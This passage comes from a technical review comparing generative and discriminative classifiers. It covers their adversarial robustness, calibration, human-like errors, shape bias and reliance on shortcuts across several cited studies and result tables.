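Every vote is a complete run of the diffusion classifier. At the earlier speed of 9.8 seconds per run, 1,000 votes would take nearly three hours for one small image. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation tenfold on CIFAR-10 and a thousandfold on ImageNet by reusing the same noise for all classes and ruling out unlikely classes early.

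### Exact joint models can be fragile too

Perhaps generative classifiers fail on photographs only because their densities are approximate. Probabilistic circuits are a good test of this because they compute their own joint distribution exactly. A circuit starts with simple distributions for single variables, then multiplies the distributions of separate groups of variables and takes weighted averages of the results, layer by layer. This structure also makes it quick to sum out missing features.

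A circuit's density can still react violently to small changes, as Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026), in *PeTeR*, found. They trained circuits on seven datasets of yes-or-no variables, then flipped one, three or five entries in each test record. They chose the flips one at a time to reduce the circuit's likelihood as much as possible. PeTeR is their method for making a trained circuit less sensitive. These are the average log-likelihoods for NLTCS, a dataset with 16 variables:

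| Entries flipped | Original circuit, intact records | Original circuit, altered records | After PeTeR, intact records | After PeTeR, altered records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.09 | −11.26 | −6.79 | −9.31 |
| 3 | −6.09 | −18.43 | −7.79 | −11.56 |
| 5 | −6.09 | −23.02 | −9.90 | −11.75 |

A single flipped entry makes a typical record about 180 times less probable under the original circuit. PeTeR reduces the drop without using any data. It takes the original circuit $\hat P$ and trains a new circuit $P$ against an adversary $Q$, which looks for the distribution that $P$ models worst:

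$$\max_P\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log P(X)]\quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{CW}(\hat P,Q)\le\epsilon$$

The distance $\mathrm{CW}$ limits how far, on average, the adversary can move records away from the original circuit's distribution. The method updates the two circuits in turn.

Ciotinga and colleagues measured likelihoods, not how often a circuit gives the wrong label. A steep fall in likelihood isn't necessarily a fault, since an altered record may really be improbable, and a detector relies on that fall to spot tampering. With five flips, the gap between intact and altered records shrinks from about 17 to less than 2 after PeTeR, so hardening the circuit could make tampering harder to detect. The test also favoured PeTeR, because the researchers chose the flips to attack the original circuit. An attack adapted to the hardened circuit would probably do more damage.

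Models that combine a neural network with a probabilistic circuit provide more direct evidence about labels. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) found that adding the circuit does not affect the robustness of the whole model. The researchers made the model more robust by changing how it combines information about each class when it makes a prediction.

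## What changes when only the weight on the generative objective is varied?

To find out whether the training objective causes the three problems, researchers need to change the objective and keep everything else the same. In most comparisons, the generative and discriminative models also differ in architecture, size and training data, and any of these could explain why one does better.

For example, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares diffusion models with 395 million parameters to a ResNet-50 with 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better, so size probably doesn't explain the difference in results, but the two kinds of network also have very different designs.

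The size of the input image can also affect how closely a model's errors match people's. Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, resembled people more closely than any earlier model in which images it got wrong, and some researchers suspected that generative training was the reason. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed that Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. They measured the overlap between models' and people's errors using error consistency, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. Imagen scored 0.31 and OpenCLIP, a discriminative model, scored 0.28. Shrinking OpenCLIP's images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised its score to 0.35, and blurring the images raised it to 0.37, both without any generative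 training.

Two studies largely avoid this problem by training the same network several times and changing how much the generative part of the loss counts.

### An invertible classifier for ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues used a normalizing flow, the same kind of invertible network as Glow. Each layer splits its input in two, leaves one half unchanged, and uses that half to compute how to scale and shift the other. Running a layer backwards is easy because the unchanged half gives the same scale and shift again.

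An ordinary flow turns images into lists of numbers that should all follow a single bell curve. This one has a separate bell curve for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all with the same width but with different centres $\mu_y$, which the network also learns. If $f(x)$ is the list for image $x$, the density of the image under class $y$ is

$$p(x|y)=\varphi\big(f(x)-\mu_y\big)\,|\det J(x)|$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and the last factor is a flow's usual correction for stretching. That factor is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. For equally common classes, this leaves

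$$p(y|x)=\frac{e^{-\|f(x)-\mu_y\|^2/2}}{\sum_{y'}e^{-\|f(x)-\mu_{y'}\|^2/2}}$$

The classifier picks the nearest centre. If the squared distance is 100 to the "cat" centre and 104 to the "dog" centre, and the other centres are much farther away, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.88.

The loss has two terms:

$$L=L_X+\beta L_Y,\qquad L_X=-\log p(x),\qquad L_Y=-\log p(y|x)$$

(This leaves out constant factors.) $L_X$ trains the network to give training images a high density, without using their labels. $L_Y$ trains it as an ordinary classifier, pulling an image towards the centre of its own class and pushing the other centres away. The network learns only the density when $\beta=0$ and only the labels when $\beta=\infty$.

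A plain generative classifier, trained on $\log p(x|y)$, gives both terms equal weight. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, trained one on CIFAR-10 with an earlier version of the method, and it misclassified 62% of the test images. Their flow needed about 4.8 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, or nearly 15,000 bits per image, while a label with ten possible classes carries at most 3.3 bits. The network can therefore reduce its loss more by modelling pixels slightly better than by learning all the labels.

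Ardizzone and colleagues fixed this by dividing the density term by the number of pixel values. With equal weights, the error then fell to 10.3%, compared with 8.7% for the same network trained on the label term alone. Mackowiak and colleagues also rescaled their weight, so even their $\beta=1$ puts much more weight on the label than plain generative training does.

### What the weight changed

Mackowiak and colleagues trained one model for each of eight values of $\beta$, and compared them with a ResNet-50. These are some of the results:

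| $\beta$ | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Corruption error | Detecting corruption (AUROC) | Change needed to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 3.9 | 98.5 | 0.68 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 4.1 | 92.5 | 0.74 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 4.7 | 86.8 | 0.66 | 0.009 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 4.9 | 83.1 | 0.56 | 0.008 |
| $\infty$ | 76.3% | 5.1 | 83.4 | 0.44 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 6.8 | 78.2 | – | 0.008 |

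The rows from 1 to $\infty$ use the same architecture, so the training goal should explain the differences between them, apart from random variation between training runs. The last row is a less controlled comparison because the invertible network follows the layout of ResNet-50 where possible but has about three times as many parameters and needs about twice as much computation.

Accuracy falls by nine percentage points as $\beta$ decreases from $\infty$ to $1$, with most of the drop at the lowest values of $\beta$. At $\beta=8$, accuracy is still less than two points below its best.

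Overconfidence measures how often the model is wrong when its confidence is at least 99.7%. Such predictions should be wrong at most 0.3% of the time, and a score of 5 means that they are wrong five times as often. The generative term seems to help, but the biggest improvement, from 6.8 to 5.1, is between ResNet-50 and the invertible network with no generative term. Mackowiak and colleagues suspect that the class centres are responsible. If the bell curves of two similar classes overlap, the model can't classify most images of either with high confidence.

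On CIFAR-10, Ardizzone and colleagues found a clearer effect of the training goal. Their combined calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.0 when they trained with the label term alone and 1.3 when they added the density term. But more generative training doesn't steadily improve calibration, since the plain generative classifier had an error of 12.6, much worse than an ordinary ResNet's 6.2. They suggest that the generative classifier's predictions were too noisy for any benefit to show.

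The generative term raised the corruption error, which summarises mistakes on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. Some of the increase is because the models with low $\beta$ also make more mistakes on clean images. But a second measure, of how much accuracy falls when images are damaged, shows no benefit either. This second measure was between 113 and 119 for the invertible networks and 109 for ResNet-50.

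The generative term made damaged images easier to detect. With no generative training, a typicality test does slightly worse than guessing. At $\beta=2$, its average AUROC is 0.74, but the results vary widely by type of damage. The test scores 0.95 or more on random noise, fog and low contrast, but 0.31 on snow and 0.44 on changes in brightness, which are both worse than guessing.

### Attacks on the invertible network

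Mackowiak and colleagues attacked 200 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that produces the target label, with no fixed limit on the change's size. The result is therefore a distance rather than an accuracy.

All the attacks on the classifiers succeeded. At $\beta=1$ they had to change each pixel by 0.016 on average, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is twice as much as for ResNet-50 and more than twice as much as for $\beta=\infty$. Because the network with $\beta=\infty$ is no harder to fool than ResNet-50, the improvement can't come from the invertible architecture. This is good evidence that the training objective has some effect on robustness.

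The effect is small, however. The altered images still look much like the originals, and it costs nine points of accuracy to get the full factor of two. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Fawzi and colleagues, adversarial training made the necessary change ten times as large, at a cost of about twelve points. (The datasets and attacks are different, so this is only a rough comparison.)

The generative networks were also more confident in their mistakes. At $\beta=1$ and $\beta=2$ they gave the attacker's label a probability of essentially 100%, even though the attack didn't require high confidence. The figure was about 61% for $\beta=\infty$ and 67% for ResNet-50. Attacks on the generative networks would therefore be harder to detect from the label probabilities.

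At $\beta=1$, a test based on the image's density detected ordinary attacks with an AUROC of 0.92. The researchers then added a term to the attack that pushed the image's density towards the median for training images. This lowered the AUROC to 0.86. Increasing the term's weight lowered it to 0.75, although the attack then needed a perturbation of 0.031. They didn't try a higher weight, so the AUROC might fall further. At $\beta=2$, the version of the attack that had reached 0.75 lowered the AUROC to 0.37, which is worse than chance (0.5).

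The attack got past the detector by lowering the contrast of the images, as a comparison with the originals shows. Flows give greyer images a higher density, as Nalisnick and colleagues had found, and this offsets the density lost to the attack's noise.

Another measurement suggests why a density term might not help a network learn much about objects. Mackowiak and colleagues tested how far away a pixel could be and still influence the network's features at a given position. For $\beta\le4$, the region of influence was only about 64 pixels wide, roughly the minimum the architecture allows, in images 224 pixels wide. It was wider at higher $\beta$. The researchers suggest that local detail may matter more for estimating densities than anything that spans the image.

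### Explanations from the latent space

The space of lists $f(x)$, called the latent space, also lets the user see how the classifier reached its decision. Since the label depends only on distances to the class centres, Mackowiak and colleagues can plot an image as a point near the centres of its most likely classes. The decision is confident if the point is close to one centre and ambiguous if it lies between two overlapping classes, while an image far from all the centres probably doesn't belong to any class.

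The distances between centres also show which classes the model treats as similar. The centres for "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" are so close that the less likely of the two gets an average probability of 20%. When an answer is uncertain, a user can therefore check whether the model is generally uncertain about that pair of classes.

Heatmaps explain individual answers in more detail. The last step of the network turns a grid of 7 by 7 cells into the final list, and it preserves distances. The squared distance to a centre is therefore a sum over the 49 cells, and so is the log-probability of a class:

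$$\log p(y|x)=\sum_{k,l}\big(\log p(w_{kl}|y)-S_{kl}\big)$$

Here $w_{kl}$ is the part of the list that belongs to cell $(k,l)$, and the numbers $S_{kl}$ divide the normalising term among the cells. For one photograph of a limpkin, a wading bird, the model assigned a probability of 33% to "limpkin" and 23% to "vulture". The heatmaps show that the head was evidence for "limpkin", while the feathers looked more like those of a vulture or an eagle.

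These maps add up exactly to the network's output, whereas many explanation tools only approximate what a network does. However, the $S_{kl}$ can take any values with the right total, and the researchers chose values that made the maps easy to read. This choice affects which cells look bright in a map for a single class, but not how two classes compare within a cell, since both have the same $S_{kl}$ subtracted.

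Generative training is also probably unnecessary for these explanations. The formula holds for any $\beta$, including $\infty$. ResNet-50's logits are also sums over grid cells, because the network ends by averaging over a 7 by 7 grid and applying a linear layer. Mackowiak and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can produce similar results for discriminative classifiers. However, an ordinary network lacks the trained density needed to say meaningfully that an image is far from every class.

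Ardizzone and colleagues used a method that does depend on the generative part. They picked random points around a class centre and ran the network backwards to see what it associates with the class. For "frog" they got only textures, not recognisable frogs, and concluded that the network identifies frogs by texture alone. This is useful to know about a classifier, but it also shows that a network can learn a density for frogs without learning their shape.

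Both teams presented examples of their explanations. They didn't measure whether the explanations helped people understand the model better, whether hiding a highlighted region changed the model's answer, or whether the explanations improved as the weight on the generative term increased. The examples therefore don't establish that generative training makes a classifier more explainable.

### JEMs at eleven weights

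Chang Ortega and colleagues asked which mixture of the two goals makes a network see most like a person. They used JEMs, in which the same logits define both the label probabilities and the density, and trained them to maximise

$$\alpha\,c\,\log p(x)+(1-\alpha)\log p(y|x)$$

for eleven values of $\alpha$, from 0 (only labels) to 1 (only density). The factor $c$ rescales the density term so that its gradient is as large as that of the label term. Otherwise one of them could be many times larger than the other, and $\alpha$ would say little about their real influence.

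They made six comparisons with people:

| What people did | What the researchers compared | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Judged how similar distorted image patches looked | Distances between the network's features | 0.6 |
| Rated how glossy 50 computer-generated surfaces looked | Gloss ratings predicted from the features | 0.5 |
| Labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, about 51 people per image | Label probabilities | 0.8 |
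| Classified distorted photographs | Which images people and networks got wrong | 0.5–0.6 |
| Classified images with the shape of one object and the texture of another | Shape bias | 0.5–0.6 |
| Marked the regions that helped them recognise an object | Regions that most influenced the network | 0.3 |

The test of gloss shows why it matters to keep the architecture the same. Storrs and colleagues (2021) found that a generative network predicted people's gloss ratings better than a discriminative ResNet did. Among the JEMs, the purely discriminative network predicted the ratings better than the purely generative one, and the mixture at $\alpha=0.5$ beat both of them as well as the two networks from the earlier study. Much of the earlier result was probably due to the difference in architecture.

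The CIFAR-10 comparison used photographs that people sometimes label differently. If 70% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 30% call it a dog, a network that resembles people should give probabilities close to 70% for cat and 30% for dog. The JEM at $\alpha=0.8$ matched people's answers most closely, although none of the networks was trained on people's disagreements.

Generative training also seems to have changed which cues the networks used. Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$, to nearly 0.7, compared with about 0.96 for people. Taking a few Langevin steps, which move an image towards higher density under the model, raised shape bias further without retraining at $\alpha\ge0.3$ but had almost no effect at $\alpha=0$. The researchers argue that texture is often enough to predict a label, while a model of whole images has to learn which shapes are plausible.

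That is hard to reconcile with the narrow regions that Mackowiak and colleagues found in their most generative networks. One possible reason for the difference is that the JEMs in the shape test were trained on compressed codes rather than pixels, and the compression may already have removed much of the fine detail that takes up a flow's capacity.

### Is the best weight really in the middle?

Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that neither extreme is ever the most human-like. This is less surprising for $\alpha=1$ than for $\alpha=0$. At $\alpha=1$ the network is trained only on $p(x)$, without labels, so the part that assigns labels keeps its random starting values. The network has to fail any comparison that depends on its labels, including those on human uncertainty, shared errors and shape bias. Only tests that use its features, such as those on gloss and similarity, are fair to it.

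Calling $\alpha=1$ "purely generative" can also mislead. Training on the joint distribution weights $\log p(x)$ and $\log p(y|x)$ equally, which corresponds to $\alpha=0.5$ apart from the rescaling by $c$. That value is close to the best in four of the six comparisons. The results are therefore compatible with the view that networks should learn the joint distribution, and they count against learning only labels or only images.

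The choice of generative objective may also matter. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* compares matched networks on recognising toxic online comments. Adding $p(x)$ to label training left accuracy on the hardest group of comments at about 35%, while training on $p(x|y)$ raised it to 61% but lowered overall accuracy from 91% to 80%. A study that varies only the weight on $p(x)$ could miss an effect like this.

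Some of the measures that compare models with people are also hard to interpret. Wolff and colleagues point out that shape bias ignores accuracy. It counts only the images that a model assigns to the shape's class or the texture's class, so a model can score highly by choosing the shape's class for a few images and unrelated classes for the rest. Error consistency can reach its highest values only if a model is about as accurate as people, so a change in $\alpha$ that alters accuracy can also alter error consistency, even if the network uses the same cues as before.

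Shape bias keeps rising as $\alpha$ grows, yet the best value in that test is reportedly around 0.5 or 0.6. The researchers plot accuracy alongside shape bias and choose the network closest to people, so a loss of accuracy at higher $\alpha$ may offset the gain in shape bias.

The experiments were also fairly small, with only two or three training runs per setting on modest Wide ResNets. Training was so unstable that the researchers had to remove a standard component (batch normalisation), lower the learning rate and add noise to the inputs. The most generative ImageNet networks needed up to five days on one graphics card, compared with four for the others. The exact best values could easily change with a different network or more runs, but the broader finding that some generative training helps is more secure because it appears in six quite different tests.

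### Human likeness is not robustness

Chang Ortega and colleagues didn't run any adversarial attacks. They warn that resembling people doesn't guarantee safety or robustness, and that a human-like network may also copy human errors. An ordinary JEM, which gives its two terms equal weight, did very badly under the attacks run by Chen and colleagues, so a weight that is good for human likeness isn't enough to stop an attack.

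*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) looked for a general link between alignment and robustness in 118 vision models. It used 106 tests, which measured either how closely the models match human or animal vision or how well they perform practical visual tasks. On average, the scores were only weakly correlated with accuracy under AutoAttack, although a few of the tests predicted it well.

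*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) starts with robust classifiers and compares their judgments with people's. The 17 classifiers, among the most robust ImageNet models on RobustBench, agreed with people 61% to 73% of the time. The estimated ceiling, based on how consistent people are with one another, was 86% to 88%. The more robust classifiers in the group didn't agree with people significantly more often. But the sample was small and included only robust models, so a link could still exist across a wider range of models.

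## Do generative classifiers rely less on misleading cues?

A classifier can fail without any attack if it has learned a shortcut. Weng, Pegios and colleagues give the example of a network meant to detect heart disease in medical images that detects pacemakers instead. Many heart patients have a pacemaker, so this works well in training, but the network will tend to miss patients without one.

Shortcuts make explanations misleading. A heatmap that highlights the area around the heart may look like sound medical reasoning when the network is only responding to the pacemaker. Shortcuts also make errors easy to provoke, since someone can add or remove a cue without knowing the network's gradients. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) found that certain attention heads (the components that pass information between words) in language models that classify text respond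 to shortcut words and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole text.

If generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts, that would support part of the claim, but it wouldn't settle whether they resist adversarial attacks. Li, Kumar and Pathak, in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, cite earlier evidence that adversarial robustness doesn't carry over to ordinary changes in the data.

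### Why training for labels might favour shortcuts

With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct label's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to that label, so it shrinks from 0.5 when $p=0.5$ to 0.01 when $p=0.99$. Once the network can identify most heart patients by their pacemakers, those patients' images have little further effect on training. The few patients without pacemakers still produce large gradients, but a big network can memorise their images instead of learning what the disease looks like.

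A generative classifier for text learns to predict each word $x_i$ from the label and the words before it:

$$\log p(x|y)=\sum_i\log p(x_i|x_{<i},y)$$

A shortcut word accounts for only one term of this sum, so the rest of the text keeps producing gradients. Li, Kumar and Pathak measured these gradients on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that people have marked as toxic or not. The discriminative model's gradients soon vanished for comments that fit the shortcut. Its gradients for toxic comments about Black people, which didn't fit the shortcut, started high but later decayed too. The generative model's gradients were similar for both groups of comments and grew slightly during training.

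This confirms that the generative model keeps learning, but what it learns may be unrelated to the label. A generative model also has to model the shortcut, because the shortcut is part of the input. A good model of heart patients' images, for example, has to include the pacemakers. As with adversarial attacks, perfect generative and discriminative models would give the same labels, so any advantage must come from how they learn from limited data.

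Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found in *Chroma-VAE* that generative training alone doesn't prevent shortcut learning. They added a small blue square to about 90% of the photographs of blond people in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They trained an ordinary classifier to recognise blond hair, then trained a separate network to reconstruct the photographs from the classifier's hidden layer. The reconstructions showed the square sharply, but the faces with it all looked much the same. The square takes very little information to store and predicts the label well, so a network with limited room stores it first.

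They then trained a hybrid whose hidden code had two parts. The model used both parts to reconstruct the image but only one to predict the hair colour. The square ended up mainly in the part that predicted the label, and most of the face in the other. A model can therefore represent a whole image and still base its label on the shortcut. (Yang and colleagues use this to train a second classifier on the part without the square.) The result fits the matched comparison on CivilComments, where adding $p(x)$ to label training didn't help.

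### Five tests with known shortcuts

Li, Kumar and Pathak compared the two kinds of classifier on five standard datasets:

- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird. In training, water birds usually appear in front of water.
- CelebA asks whether a person is blond. Few of the blond people are men.
- Camelyon17 asks whether tissue contains a tumour. The test slides come from a hospital that is not in the training data.
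- FMoW asks what a satellite image shows. The test uses later images and counts the region with the worst results.
- CivilComments asks whether a comment is toxic. Mentions of certain groups, such as Muslims or women, are correlated with the label.

For images, the generative classifiers were diffusion models, which pick the label that best helps them remove noise, and the discriminative ones were ResNets. For text, both were transformers. The researchers trained all the classifiers from scratch and used no information about the shortcuts, even to choose the settings. They also tried three discriminative methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. In this table, "hard cases" means the worst-served group, or the new hospital for Camelyon17:

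| Dataset | Overall, ordinary | Overall, generative | Hard cases, ordinary | Hard cases, best remedy | Hard cases, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

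The generative classifiers did best on the hard cases in all five datasets. On CelebA, however, they beat the best remedy by only half a point. That remedy, which just balances the classes in the training data, had higher overall accuracy, at 94.1%.

The biggest improvement, on Waterbirds, may come from better accuracy on the whole task rather than a special resistance to shortcuts. When the researchers plotted accuracy on hard cases against overall accuracy, the generative classifiers for Waterbirds and FMoW scored higher on both but lay on the same line as the discriminative ones. On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers did better on hard cases than discriminative ones with the same overall accuracy, which is more direct evidence that they rely less on shortcuts.

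The diffusion models also drew on outside data, because they worked on compressed codes from an encoder trained on other images. The researchers replaced the encoder with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset. Accuracy on the hard cases of Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, but accuracy on Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. The encoder therefore explains some of the lead on Waterbirds, but not most of it.

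### When a generative classifier ignores the cue

Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied artificial data to see when the advantage holds. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. A core feature follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and a standard deviation of 0.15, so it alone is enough to classify practically every input. A shortcut feature has the same sign as the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 further features are noise.

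The generative classifier was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a normal distribution to each class and assumes both classes have the same covariance. The discriminative one was logistic regression. Their overall accuracy was similar, but LDA did much better on examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong class. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples.

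When features are independent given the label, LDA weights each one by the distance between its class means divided by its variance within a class. The core feature's weight is $2/0.15^2\approx 89$. If the shortcut takes the values 1 and −1, its class means are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance within a class is 0.36, so its weight is $1.6/0.36\approx 4.4$. The core feature therefore determines the prediction almost every time the two disagree.

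The advantage disappears if the core feature is less reliable. With a standard deviation of 0.6, its weight drops to 5.6, while the shortcut's weight stays at 4.4. When the two features disagree, LDA gets about 37% of inputs wrong. In the experiments, LDA did worse than logistic regression in this setting, both overall and on the hard cases.

LDA also gives the shortcut too much weight. A cue that is right 90% of the time should shift the log-odds by $\ln 9\approx 2.2$, but LDA shifts them by 4.4 because it models the cue's two separate values as one broad bell curve. A classifier with the true distribution would get only about 16% of the conflicting inputs wrong. So the training data justify some of LDA's reliance on the shortcut, and the rest comes from a bad density model.

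Which classifier did better also depended on how strong the noise was. With 32 training examples, LDA tended to do better on both measures when the noise was strong, because logistic regression overfitted to it. When the noise was weak, logistic regression did better on both. At noise levels in between, logistic regression was often better overall and LDA better on the hard cases.

### The opposite result with matched networks

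Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, object that comparing LDA with logistic regression mixes up the training goal with how each method finds its weights. LDA calculates them with an exact formula that suits nearly normal data, while logistic regression finds them step by step. They therefore compared two small neural networks trained in the same way on similar data. The discriminative one was a standard network with 17,410 parameters. The generative one, MADE, had 18,440 parameters and predicted each feature from the label and the features before it.

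The shortcut again agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network was more accurate than MADE at every amount of training data, overall and on the worst group, and more data didn't fully eliminate MADE's reliance on the shortcut. A pair of small transformers showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that generative training doesn't guarantee protection from shortcuts, but weaker evidence about what a good generative model would do, because MADE seems to have been a poor one. Within each class, the shortcut values come from two clusters, one with 90% of the examples and one with 10%. MADE predicts a single normal distribution for each feature, so it can't represent both clusters, and the generative transformer has the same limitation.

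MADE's accuracy also fell almost to chance as the researchers added noise features. These features have the same distribution under both labels, so they would cancel out in an accurate density model. MADE must have learned false differences between the classes.

### Film reviews and toxic comments

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite film reviews in either Gen Z slang or mock Shakespearean English while keeping the opinion the same. Positive reviews were mostly in slang and negative ones mostly Shakespearean in the training data, but the style was random in the test data.

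They compared BERT, a discriminative text classifier, with GPT-2 used generatively, which scores the whole review under each label. When the style matched the opinion in 90% of the training reviews, BERT's accuracy on the worst group was about 27%, and GPT-2's was close to zero. Both had an overall accuracy of about 90%. (That figure presumably comes from reviews in which the style still matched. With random styles, a model that fails on one of four equal groups can't score above 75%.)

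The gap between the models widened as the style became a better cue, which suggests that GPT-2 relied on it more than BERT did. But GPT-2 also did worse on the worst group when the split was 50/50 and the style carried no information about the opinion, so part of the gap must have another cause. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design, size and earlier training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training goal.

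On CivilComments, they also tried a version of GPT-2 that learns to predict the comment first and the label last. It learns $p(x)$ and $p(y|x)$ rather than $p(x|y)$. They trained three sizes of each model from scratch, and these are the accuracies on the worst group:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| GPT-2, label first | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% |
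| GPT-2, label last | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% |

The small model probably scored zero because it learned nothing useful about toxicity and called every comment non-toxic, not because it learned a shortcut. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, and its other scores also match what that strategy would get on a dataset where 88.6% of comments are non-toxic.

The results for the larger models contradict the earlier study more directly. Li, Kumar and Pathak got 61.4% on the worst group with the label first and 35.4% with the label last, while Kasa, Raavi and colleagues got a higher score with the label last. Each team used the same architecture for both versions.

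How the teams chose their models may explain some of this. Li, Kumar and Pathak used class-balanced accuracy, which counts the rare toxic comments as heavily as all the others together. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues used a score that weights each class by its size, which favors models that label fewer comments toxic. The generative model with 61.4% on the worst group was 79.8% accurate overall, less than it would score by calling everything non-toxic, so it must have wrongly marked many harmless comments as toxic. A discriminative classifier with a lower threshold for "toxic" could similarly raise its worst-group accuracy while lowering its overall accuracy, so these figures don't show which model relies less on the shortcut.

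### Sample size, calibration and noise

Many of the same researchers had already compared text classifiers on data without deliberate shortcuts. In *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran 2,835 experiments on nine datasets, with training sets from 128 examples up to the full data. Ng and Jordan had found that generative classifiers do better with little data and discriminative ones with more. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues found that whether this holds depends on the size of the network.

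With twelve layers, generative transformers outperformed a discriminative one when data were scarce, but their lead shrank as the data grew. With one layer, every method performed close to chance on small datasets, and only the discriminative model kept improving with more data. It is therefore less surprising that the smallest generative model, which also had one layer, failed on CivilComments. When training started from pretrained models, BERT beat GPT-2 on most datasets, whatever the amount of data.

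They also damaged the test texts and measured how much damage it took to lower a model's score by 10% from its best. These are the results for twelve layers:

| Model | Share of words deleted | Share of words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Generative, word by word | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Generative, text diffusion | 54.5% | 35.6% |

The two generative models differ more from each other than the diffusion model does from the discriminative one. The diffusion model is trained to restore hidden words, so its advantage may come from training on damaged text rather than from modelling the joint distribution.

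Generative training didn't improve calibration either. On film reviews with five grades, the discriminative model's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well at every sample size. A model that learned by filling in masked words, including the label, was as well calibrated only with plenty of data. The diffusion model, in the form tested, gave no graded probabilities.

### Shape bias in image generators

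People mostly recognise objects by shape, while many image classifiers rely on texture. If generative classifiers rely more on shape, they might be using better cues. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* with three text-to-image generators: Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which are diffusion models, and Parti, which generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. They prompted each model with phrases such as "A bad photo of a dog" and chose the label under which the model estimated the test image to be most likely.

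On test images such as a dog with the texture of a clock, Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. People averaged 96%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 21%.

These models differ from the ResNet in much more than the training goal, including their size, training data and knowledge of language. The wording of the prompts can also matter a great deal. CLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to text, had a shape bias of 80% with a single prompt and 57% when the researchers averaged over 80 prompts.

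Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training contributed to shape bias. Noise hides fine texture more than overall shape. Across the models they studied, those that did better on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias, with a correlation of 0.59. To test the idea, they trained a ResNet-50 to predict labels from images with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images.

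This control shows that a discriminative network can get much of the same effect. It also shows why shape bias can be misleading. With noise in both training and testing, the network chose shape over texture more often, but its accuracy on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images fell from 56% to 43%, and its errors overlapped less with people's.

### What blurring can explain

Wolff and colleagues argue that generative training isn't needed to get human-like results, and that the small size of Imagen's input images can explain why it got them. When they blurred the test images, an ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 with no extra training, slightly higher than the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had retrained with noise. Blurring raised the shape bias and error consistency of almost every model they tried, up to a point.

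This table brings together the main results. Accuracy and error consistency are for the 17 sets of unusual images:

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.93 | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 0.92 | 58% | 0.23 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken images | 0.91 | 75% | 0.35 |
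| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.96 | 72% | 0.37 |

Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it imitates human vision. In the original experiments, people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and at such short exposures the visual system passes on little fine detail. The blur that best matched people's errors was also close to the blur that best matched measured human sensitivity to detail.

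Because error consistency depends on accuracy, some of the improvement probably comes from bringing OpenCLIP's accuracy down to the human level. Wolff and colleagues calculated that error consistency can reach its maximum only at an accuracy of 67%, and that it falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

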